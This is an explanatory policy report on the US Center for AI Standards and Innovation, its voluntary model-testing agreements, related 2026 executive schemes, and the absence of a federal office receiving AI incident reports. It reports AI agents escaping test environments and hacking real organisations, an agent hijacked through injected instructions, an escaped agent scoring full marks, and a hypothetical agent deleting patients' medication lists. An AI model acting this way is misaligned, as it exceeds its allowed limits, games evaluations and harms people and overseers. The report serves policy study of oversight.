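# CAISI's voluntary testing agreements and the missing federal receiver for AI incident reports

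## What is CAISI, and what changed when it replaced the AI Safety Institute?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office of the US government that tests the most capable artificial intelligence models, American and foreign, and writes guidance on measuring and securing them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency within the Department of Commerce. The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, took the name CAISI in June 2025, and by late October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Developers give it access to their models under voluntary agreements.

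The United States has no designated federal office to receive reports when an advanced AI model causes serious damage or nearly does. CAISI is an obvious candidate because it already works with the companies that build these models, but it wasn't created for that purpose. It is a standards body, and standards bodies do a fairly narrow range of work.

### What a standards body does

NIST (2026) describes itself as the nation's "lead agency for measurement science and standards". In practice, it calibrates instruments, supplies laboratories with reference materials of known composition, keeps official time and runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's topic page on AI, lists all of these services and now uses the administration's new term for AI.

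A standard here is an agreed way of doing or measuring something. Companies mostly follow NIST's guidance because their customers expect it or because it saves them from writing their own, though a regulator or a contract can later make a voluntary standard compulsory. NIST's best-known work on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, is a voluntary guide for organisations on managing the risks of their AI systems.

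Car safety shows how this differs from other public work on dangerous technology. A standards body helps crash laboratories agree on how to measure the force on a dummy's neck, while a regulator decides how much force is too much and holds manufacturers to that limit. The American regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes how the agency runs cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. A manufacturer cannot lawfully sell a new car that fails those standards, and the agency can order a recall.

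An investigator tries to establish why a particular crash happened. The National Transportation Safety Board does this for selected road accidents. It can demand evidence, but its recommendations are not binding. An emergency responder, such as the fire crew at the roadside, tries to stop things getting worse in the next hour, whatever the cause.

Different recipients need different things from a report of the same car accident. A fire crew needs a call within minutes. An investigator needs the wreckage left undisturbed, and a regulator needs to know whether the same brake has failed in other cars. A standards body can usually wait for a year's worth of cases and study the pattern. CAISI's habits and tools come from standards work.

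### From the Safety Institute to CAISSI

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). He gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely, benchmarks for auditing harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and procedures for red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws by attacking it). Within days, the Commerce Department announced an institute inside NIST to take on much of this work, though the order itself had not created one.

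NIST still lists the institute's work from before the change of government. The institute published draft guidelines for comment and worked with its British counterpart to test a model before its release. The Departments of Commerce and State also held the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order telling his science, AI and national security advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to draw up an action plan for AI, according to an excerpt on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. The institute continued to exist after the revocation because it had never depended on the text of Biden's order.

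The Department of Commerce set out CAISI's new direction on 3 June 2025 in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick announced the new name, listed six tasks and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He kept the office within NIST, and NIST (2025) repeated in slides prepared the same month that CAISI would continue to operate there.

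The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, gave CAISI a longer and more varied list of jobs. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), CAISI was to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, publish guidelines for federal agencies to run their own evaluations, and convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year. It would also help collect intelligence on foreign AI projects and support research into keeping AI systems under control. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a January 2026 hearing, also lists leading the evaluation of national security risks from frontier models, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and mentions a recommendation that NIST and CAISI strengthen the government's capacity for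 AI incident response.

The latest name change is harder to date. It almost certainly resulted from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". NIST had retitled its topic page by the next day. On 2 October, the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quoted NIST as saying that it was still updating its communications. By 28 October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) was describing the center as "recently renamed". The change therefore happened in the four weeks or so between the order and that article.

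Very little else changed with it. The center's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's 2025 list of tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI" and two mentions of a NIST laboratory removed. The scope of the work is also the same, because Trump's order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). That definition, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans, so it would include a spam filter. Wiley's lawyers point out that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, although Trump also asked for draft legislation that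 could alter the definition.

A less visible change, in whom the center reports to, may matter more. In November 2026 two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent director at the time and an allocation of $10 million a year. Some people thought the arrangement would bring it prominence and perhaps money, while critics feared that political appointees would soften or suppress its findings. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

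### What the 2025 change dropped, kept and added

The office changed most in June 2025, though much carried over. The table compares its work under Biden, including the instructions in his order, with the mission Lutnick announced.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Innovation in commercial AI, with systems secure to national security standards |
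| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Kept |
| Guidance | Guidelines, benchmarks and red-teaming procedures | Kept, as best practices and voluntary standards, mainly on security |
| Risks singled out | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; evasion of human control; discriminatory outputs | "Demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples |
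| Foreign AI | No comparable task for NIST in Biden's order | Added: assess adversaries' systems, including for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Relations with industry | One partner among several in government | Added: industry's primary point of contact for testing and research |
| Work abroad | A network of fellow institutes | Added: oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek US dominance of AI standards |
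| Power to compel a company | None | None |

Biden's order defined the models of greatest concern partly by their potential for "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Lutnick named three dangers and did not include loss of control. He introduced them with "such as," which left room for others, and a month later the White House put research on AI control into the Action Plan, so the subject did not disappear from CAISI's work. But his short list defines the office and is still the one on its web page.

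Discrimination disappeared more completely from the office's mission. Under Biden, red-teaming explicitly included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Lutnick didn't mention such outputs, and in the Action Plan the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. With its present mission, CAISI would have little reason to investigate, for example, a hiring system that rejected older applicants, however many people it affected.

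The center's publications reflect its emphasis on foreign systems. The models at the top of NIST's list of the center's recent evaluations come from DeepSeek and Z.ai, both Chinese companies. Despite this turn towards rivalry, the center has continued its joint work with the British institute.

Lutnick calls CAISI industry's "primary point of contact", but only "to facilitate testing and collaborative research". CAISI's coordination with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies likewise concerns evaluations and evaluation methods. None of its six tasks involves taking reports from a company about something that has already gone wrong. Still, engineers at the developers and at CAISI know one another because of this role, which would help somewhat in an emergency.

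### Welcome and criticism

Lutnick argued that rules and censorship had been holding innovators back and that the government could check systems for security without doing so. Some people who cared more about safety than deregulation were also pleased, mostly because they had feared worse. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the institute's core mission had continued under a new name, and took this as a sign of support from both parties, industry and the public. *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), from the trade outlet Nextgov, reported that the focus had shifted towards the potential of commercial AI but that CAISI would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

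Paulo Carvao (2025), a commentator at the Harvard Kennedy School, was less comfortable with the announcement. The next day, he called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because CAISI was to hold systems to national security standards while innovators would no longer be limited by those same standards. A month later he objected more strongly, arguing that the new name marked the administration's choice to shift the focus of AI governance from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

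Both readings fit the evidence, because the advocates were describing functions and Carvao was describing purpose. The testing, the agreements and the guidance all survived, but the list of tasks shows that the purpose changed. Although Carvao worries about accountability, the old institute could not hold a company to account either, since it had no power to order a test, stop a release or fine anyone. It did take a broader view of which harms it should address, and that view would matter a good deal to an office deciding which reports to take seriously.

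### CAISI's legal basis

No statute appears to establish CAISI. According to the House committee's briefing, the Biden administration created the office in 2023 and Lutnick restructured it in 2025. The briefing also mentions the AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024, a bill that "would authorize a similar center". The committee approved the bill that year, but it did not become law. CAISI therefore exists because successive Commerce Secretaries have wanted it, and a future one could refocus it again or close it without asking Congress.

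CAISI's authority comes from NIST, whose founding statute allows it to develop measurement standards, help industry with technology and enter into research agreements with companies. FedScoop describes CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, as one such agreement. It allows government and private researchers to work together, and its first product was a set of 600 chemistry questions for judging how much help a model gives a user with potentially dangerous work. Congress added a section on AI to NIST's statute (15 U.S.C. 278h-1) in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The section directs NIST to support research, technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, and to produce the risk management framework, which is voluntary by law.

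These provisions give CAISI plenty of room to study AI failures and publish advice about them, but they do not let it demand a company's internal logs, order a repair or impose a penalty. They also do not require anyone at NIST to take a developer's report of a failure.

Congress has given NIST broader powers at least once. After the World Trade Center collapsed, it passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST send teams to investigate serious building failures and subpoena evidence. Even under that law, NIST cannot make anyone change a building code. The precedent suggests that a standards agency can take on some of an investigator's work if Congress writes the power into law.

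### Incidents, reporting duties and intake mandates

An AI incident is an event in which someone attacks or misuses an AI system, or the system malfunctions, and harm follows or could have followed. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself, to tidy its appointment records. The agent misinterprets its instructions and deletes the medication lists of 4,000 patients. Staff notice within the hour and restore the lists from a backup before anyone receives a wrong dose. This is still an incident because patients could have been harmed, and other hospitals using the same agent would want to know about it.

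Whether they do hear depends on two kinds of rule that are easily confused. A reporting duty is a legal obligation on a company. In this example, it might require the agent's developer to tell the government what happened within a fixed number of days of learning of it. An intake mandate is a legal instruction to an agency, specifying which office receives the report and what that office must do next, such as confirming receipt, judging urgency, protecting confidential details and warning others at risk.

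If a legislature requires companies to report AI incidents but neglects the intake, the reports may sit unread or go to an office with no authority to pass them on. An agency with an intake mandate but no matching duty on companies has to rely on voluntary reports. Reporting also depends on what a company thinks will happen to it afterward. A developer that expects a lawsuit may describe the hospital's deleted records in as few words as the rules allow, or decide that an error caught within the hour was never an incident.

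CAISI's published mission contains neither kind of rule. NIST's list of the center's work includes a recent publication called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. A standards body can offer this sort of advice, which a developer may consult before an incident and is free to ignore. Nobody has yet given CAISI the instruction it would need to receive the developer's report after an incident and be responsible for what happens to that report.

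## What do the voluntary testing agreements commit developers and the government to?

CAISI has testing agreements with five frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The companies let government evaluators examine their models, often before release, and the evaluators tell the companies what they found. NIST announced the agreements in two press releases, neither of which mentions incidents. In 2026 the White House set up two more voluntary schemes, one for early government access to models with strong hacking abilities and one for oversight within the companies. None of these agreements or schemes seems to have been designed to collect incident reports.

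### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The first two agreements date from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agency announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, and the two sides would do research together on measuring risks and reducing them. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. (Press coverage followed on 30 August, and NIST's page also carries a date in February 2025, when the agency updated it.)

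NIST announced agreements with the other three companies on 5 May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It said that the new agreements built on "previously announced partnerships", presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the parties had renegotiated these to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. NIST gave no date for the renegotiation, but since the revised terms reflect the Action Plan, the parties probably settled them between July 2025 and May 2026.

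NIST also did not explain which terms had changed, but its description of the purpose is noticeably different. In 2024 the agency wrote about advancing the science of AI safety "across a range of risk areas". By 2026 it promised the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition", with national security as the main subject of the tests. Voluntary improvements to the companies' products remained one of the aims.

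No other frontier developer appears to have signed since May. CAISI's partnership with Scale AI differs from these agreements because Scale does not submit a frontier model of its own for testing.

### How an evaluation works

A pre-release evaluation begins when a developer gives CAISI access to a new model. NIST has not published a standard timetable, so it is unclear how long the evaluators usually get.

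According to NIST, developers frequently give evaluators versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none at all. This is because a released model will normally refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and an evaluator who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. The difference matters because users regularly find ways around refusals. To learn how well the safeguards work, evaluators also have to test the version the public will use.

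The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, because a good question about weapons design may contain classified information and judging the answer may require someone who has worked on such weapons. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. For instance, a chemist from another department might notice that a model's recipe would fail.

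CAISI then passes its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. It might strengthen a safeguard, delay the release or change nothing.

Testing can continue after a model is released. In September 2025, OpenAI described how CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and kept testing its security after release. CAISI staff found two security flaws that, combined with a method of hijacking the agent, would have let an attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them. The case shows that CAISI and a developer can exchange urgent technical information quickly, but the information went from CAISI to the company, whereas an incident report would have to go from a developer to the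 government.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month since the first agreements, including evaluations of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break down the total by company, by subject or by whether the tests came before or after release, and it has published only a few of the results.

One published evaluation is the joint American and British test of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The two institutes ran separate but complementary tests of the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development, and compared it with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the American cybersecurity test, o1 attempted 40 publicly available hacking challenges and solved 45% of them, while the best comparison model solved 35%. It solved every challenge that any of the other models had solved, plus three cryptography challenges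 that none of them had.

The ten-point gap amounts to four of the 40 challenges. The testers also found that their version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted their software to help it recover from errors. They described their findings as preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Current models are far more capable than o1, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the caution about how much a short test can establish still applies.

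The methods are also still developing. On 24 November 2026 the center asked for public comment, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on a draft about measuring "uplift", the difference a model makes to what a person can accomplish. A model that answers chemistry questions perfectly may still be of little use to a novice who can't handle the equipment, and a less knowledgeable model might help a great deal if it is good at spotting beginners' mistakes. Measuring uplift usually requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, which is slower and more expensive than marking a set of answers.

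### Legal form, withdrawal and confidentiality

The 2024 agreements are memoranda of understanding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. Such a memorandum records what each side intends to do, and ordinarily neither can sue the other for failing to do it. NIST called the 2026 documents only "agreements". They could also be memoranda, or they could be cooperative research and development agreements, a type of contract that federal laboratories use for joint work with companies.

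The choice between a cooperative research agreement and a memorandum would matter most for confidentiality. The law on cooperative research agreements bars a federal laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that its partner supplies, and lets it protect some of the research results for up to five years. Under a memorandum, the parties write more of the confidentiality terms themselves, though general laws still protect trade secrets held by the government.

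No federal law required the five companies to sign, and presumably any of them could leave, perhaps after a period of notice. Congress could change this by passing one of the bills that would make testing compulsory. For now, the companies have some reasons to stay, since they receive expert testing, including tests based on classified knowledge that they couldn't easily buy elsewhere, and maintain good relations with a government that can make trouble for them in other ways. The government's commitment isn't very firm either, because CAISI has no statutory basis.

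Neither of NIST's announcements includes the text of an agreement, and NIST does not appear to have published the texts elsewhere. The public record therefore does not show whether any clause requires a developer to notify CAISI of an incident. NIST writes that the agreements support "information-sharing". That phrase may well be broad enough to let an OpenAI engineer call a contact at CAISI about a security breach, but it does not commit the company to reporting one.

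Even if a notice clause exists, it would cover only the developers that have signed, and a memorandum would probably carry no penalty for ignoring it. Confidentiality could also limit what CAISI does with the information it receives. Suppose one developer's agent escaped from its test environment through a flaw in software that four other developers also use. Those four would need to hear about it within hours. If CAISI had learned of the flaw under a promise of confidentiality, it might have to ask the first developer's permission before warning them.

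### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI's latest agreements (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order is mainly about cybersecurity. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access to powerful models. The NSA handles electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, while CISA defends civilian ones.

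The procedure starts with a classified set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model", meaning its abilities exceed a certain threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, aiming to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. For example, a power company might use the model to find holes in its own systems before criminals have a comparable model.

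The 30 days in the order end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* leaves out this distinction, summarising the order as asking companies to share models before releasing them to the public. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, reported that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

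BGR also noticed that the final version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the three agencies had to consult. The Secretary takes part through the director of NIST, which is the closest CAISI comes to having a role. The order does not name CAISI, although CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. It is fair to say that the order gave intelligence and security officials the leading role in one part of the field, while CAISI kept its own agreements. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation of frontier AI, which overlooks CAISI's work.

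Shortly before a model's first outside users get it, the officials involved learn how well it can hack. The tests measure only cyber abilities, so the officials do not necessarily learn about its knowledge of biology or its tendency to ignore instructions. The order does not provide for follow-up after release. The government would also get no access period for a model that a company used only internally, because the period is counted back from a planned release.

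Trump did not include incident reporting in the order. He created a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, and he told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Neither measure gives a developer an office to contact when its own agent misbehaves. He also ruled out reading the framework as a compulsory licensing or approval scheme.

### The unpublished framework

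The White House said the agencies had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, and an official confirmed this on 3 August. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

The fullest account of what happened next is 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It describes a closed meeting at the White House on 4 August. More than ten companies sent representatives, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Officials showed them the framework but did not plan to publish it. The framework applied only to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service or one it authorises. Officials told the companies that for now the government would not ask for voluntary tests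 of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

People at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may have been less final than the White House had suggested. The administration had not put any single department or official in charge. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work jointly, so a developer with an urgent problem would have had no single lead office to contact.

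On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). The signatories came from across the political spectrum, including the free-market groups R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity as well as the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might need to keep some parts secret, but objected that it had withheld even the basic structure. They said this could favour the large companies that had seen it over smaller and open-source developers, and left Congress to write AI laws without knowing what the administration was already doing. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

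The framework is unpublished, so nobody outside the meeting can rule out that it has a section on incidents. But the order didn't call for one, and it would be odd to keep a procedure for reporting incidents secret, because the procedure only works if the people who discover a problem know it exists.

The scheme is arguably less voluntary than it looks. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House was running a "soft compliance" system, in which a company cannot really refuse once officials decide that its model is a national security risk. Two events in June support this view. The Commerce Department's export control bureau issued an order that forced Anthropic to take two of its leading models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of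 its GPT-5.6 models to a small number of partners, whom officials approved one by one.

So the government can put heavy pressure on a developer when officials are already worried about a model, but it is much harder to use that pressure to get a report of an incident they do not know about.

### The White House Accord

The second scheme is broader but relies more on the companies themselves. On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the document a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and interprets it as a decision to stay with self-regulation.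 The phrase "morally binding" implies that the commitments do not bind the companies legally.

The Accord sets out four layers of company oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions internal controls, audits and board supervision. The fourth layer seems to be a safety team inside the company. Large firms oversee their accounts in a similar way. Employees follow set procedures, an internal team checks that they do, an outside auditor checks the team's work, and the directors are responsible for the whole process.

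The commitments came without firm dates at first. On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will be hiring auditors a month before anyone has settled the standards the auditors are supposed to check. This needn't be a serious problem, because an auditor can spend the first weeks learning how a company works, but early audits will have to rely mostly on the company's own rules.

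Under the Accord, a company's managers, directors and auditor learn the most. An auditor with access to internal records could discover, for example, that a developer had logged nine escapes from its test environments and investigated only two. Audits tend to come at intervals, so this one might take place months after the escapes. Neither Duball's nor Mascellino's summary of the commitments includes telling the government about an incident. Unless the detailed standards add such a step, the auditor might report the finding only to the board.

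The three schemes cover overlapping sets of companies. Nobody has published a list of developers that use the framework under Executive Order 14409, so the table shows which companies were named as attending the August meeting.

| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | Named at the August meeting | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
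| Google | May 2026, through Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | None announced | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | None announced | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | May 2026 | No | Yes |

Meta and Nvidia both campaign for open-weight models, which the August framework leaves out. So either company could release an open model to the public without testing under CAISI's agreements or by the NSA. Incidents with these models are also the hardest for a developer to notice, because the models run on other people's computers.

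### Test results and incident reports

The government would still need incident reports even if CAISI tested every important model thoroughly enough to know what could go wrong. Incident reports and test results provide different kinds of information, and more testing wouldn't remove the differences.

The hospital whose AI agent deleted its patients' medication lists could have been using a model that CAISI had tested before release and scored highly for handling records. The deletion also depended on how the hospital had worded its instructions, how its database was arranged, and the permission to delete that someone had given the agent. An evaluator can't try every such combination, and most of them don't exist yet at the time of the test.

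Rare failures are also hard to catch, even for a careful evaluator. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in every 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who gives it 500 tasks has about a 95% chance of seeing no failures. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times daily. The evaluator would need to run about 30,000 tasks to detect the problem reliably, and there might not be time for that before release.

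CAISI tests a particular version of a model on dates arranged with the developer. The developer may later connect the model to new tools or let it work longer without supervision. Some of the most serious incidents may also happen before CAISI has seen the model, while the developer is still training it or using it for its own research.

In October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. Such an incident may occur "during agent development, evaluation, or use", and it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The document also defines a near-miss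 as a case in which a control incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk but did not occur.

The agencies' definition of a control incident is narrower than the everyday idea of an AI incident. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. It would still be an incident in the sense used in this report, because someone has attacked an AI system. The agencies' definition also covers actions other than hacking, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery when it shouldn't.

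The agencies had recent cases in mind. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). These incidents happened during testing, but a test result shows how well the model did on the task. An agent that broke out of its environment and found the answer on somebody else's server might get full marks. To learn about the break-in, the government would need a separate incident report giving the time of the escape, the systems the agent entered, the surviving evidence and whether anyone has stopped the agent.

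More and better testing is still worth having. Jake Taylor, who helped create CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) proposes public, standardised testing tools as the remedy. CAISI could also use such tools after an incident to reproduce the failure and check whether other models share it, but only if it knew the failure had happened.

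For most incidents inside a company, that knowledge begins with the company's own monitoring. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models during testing, because there is too much data for people to read. CyberScoop reported that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. The October guidance asks developers to improve their monitoring and, as its ninth practice, to notify the government when an incident occurs, but developers can decline to do either.

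## Does any federal rule require AI incidents to be reported, or any agency to receive the reports?

No federal rule appears to require developers to report AI incidents as such, and no federal law appears to require any agency to receive the reports. The October 2026 guidance, Executive Order 14409 and the Accord are all voluntary. Some AI incidents must be reported to a federal agency for other reasons, such as a breach of a company's network, a car crash or an injury caused by a medical device. The compulsory reports specifically about frontier AI go to state governments.

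### The federal reporting rule that lapsed

The federal government came closest to a reporting duty under President Biden. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president demand information from companies for national defence. In Executive Order 14110, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to use the Act to require reports from AI developers. According to the text in AGORA, companies building the largest models had to report their training plans and how they protected training from attack. They also had to report who owned and held a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), how they protected those weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

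Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The main threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about twelve days to reach the 10^26 threshold.

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun to collect this information. That September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, proposed a regulation to collect it every quarter. Companies would have had to report any large training runs under way or planned for the next six months, and then answer the bureau's follow-up questions.

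Neither the order nor the proposal required a company to report an incident. A developer had to explain how it protected its weights, but it did not explicitly have to report their theft. A strict reading might have required the developer to include a theft in its next report, because the theft changed who possessed the weights. The proposal also let the bureau ask for other information about safety, reliability or national security, so officials could perhaps have asked about an incident they already knew about, but the answer might have come months after the event.

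Biden did include one incident-reporting measure elsewhere in the order. He told the health department to work with patient safety organisations on a way to record clinical errors caused by AI, including specifications for a central repository. Hospitals would have taken part voluntarily.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind Commerce's proposed rule. The rule had never taken effect. In the Action Plan, as AGORA reproduces it, the White House explained that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, and a later president could use it again as long as Congress keeps renewing it. The reports would presumably go to the export control bureau, which Commerce chose in 2024. Biden's order had NIST write the guidance for the red-team tests.

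### Why Congress made cyber reporting compulsory

Congress has already debated a similar question about hacking. Until 2022, the government relied mostly on companies to report breaches of their systems voluntarily. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law on 15 March 2022, is supposed to replace much of that voluntary reporting with mandatory reports to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

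Two cyberattacks changed the politics. In September 2019 Russian hackers got into SolarWinds software, which many large organisations used to manage their networks. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the compromised version, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 private networks. The government found out more than a year later, when the security firm FireEye told it. In May 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages along the East Coast.

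Senators Mark Warner and Susan Collins described both cases in speeches on 22 July 2021, printed in the Congressional Record under the title *Cyber Incident Notification Act* (2021). Collins pointed out that FireEye had no legal obligation to tell anyone. Warner said the government could not "rely upon the good will of private entities" and that nobody had been responsible for collecting information on the scale of such attacks. He also complained that some companies used the patchwork of existing guidelines as an excuse not to report.

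Collins asked how much sooner the government would have known about SolarWinds if reporting had been compulsory. This is uncertain because a company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, and FireEye came forward soon after discovering its own. Pooled reports might have helped somewhat, since a few organisations had seen suspicious activity months earlier without recognising that it was part of a larger attack. AI developers would also be unable to report incidents they hadn't noticed.

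The senators' bill would have given companies 24 hours to report an incident. Congress settled on 72 hours for an incident and 24 for a ransom payment. *CIRCIA*, a Congressional Research Service briefing (Jaikaran, 2024), also describes the protections companies received in return. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information laws, litigants cannot obtain them for use in a trial, and a regulator cannot base an enforcement action on what a company has reported, although it can act on the same facts if it learns them another way. Warner had told the Senate that many business organisations would now accept compulsory reporting on terms like these.

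### What CIRCIA would cover, and when

The act leaves most of the detail to a regulation, which CISA proposed in April 2024. A company in a critical infrastructure sector would have to report a "substantial cyber incident", which Jaikaran summarises under four effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's IT systems
- a serious effect on the safety or resilience of the systems that run its physical operations
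- disruption of its ability to do business
- exposure of its data through a supplier, such as a cloud provider.

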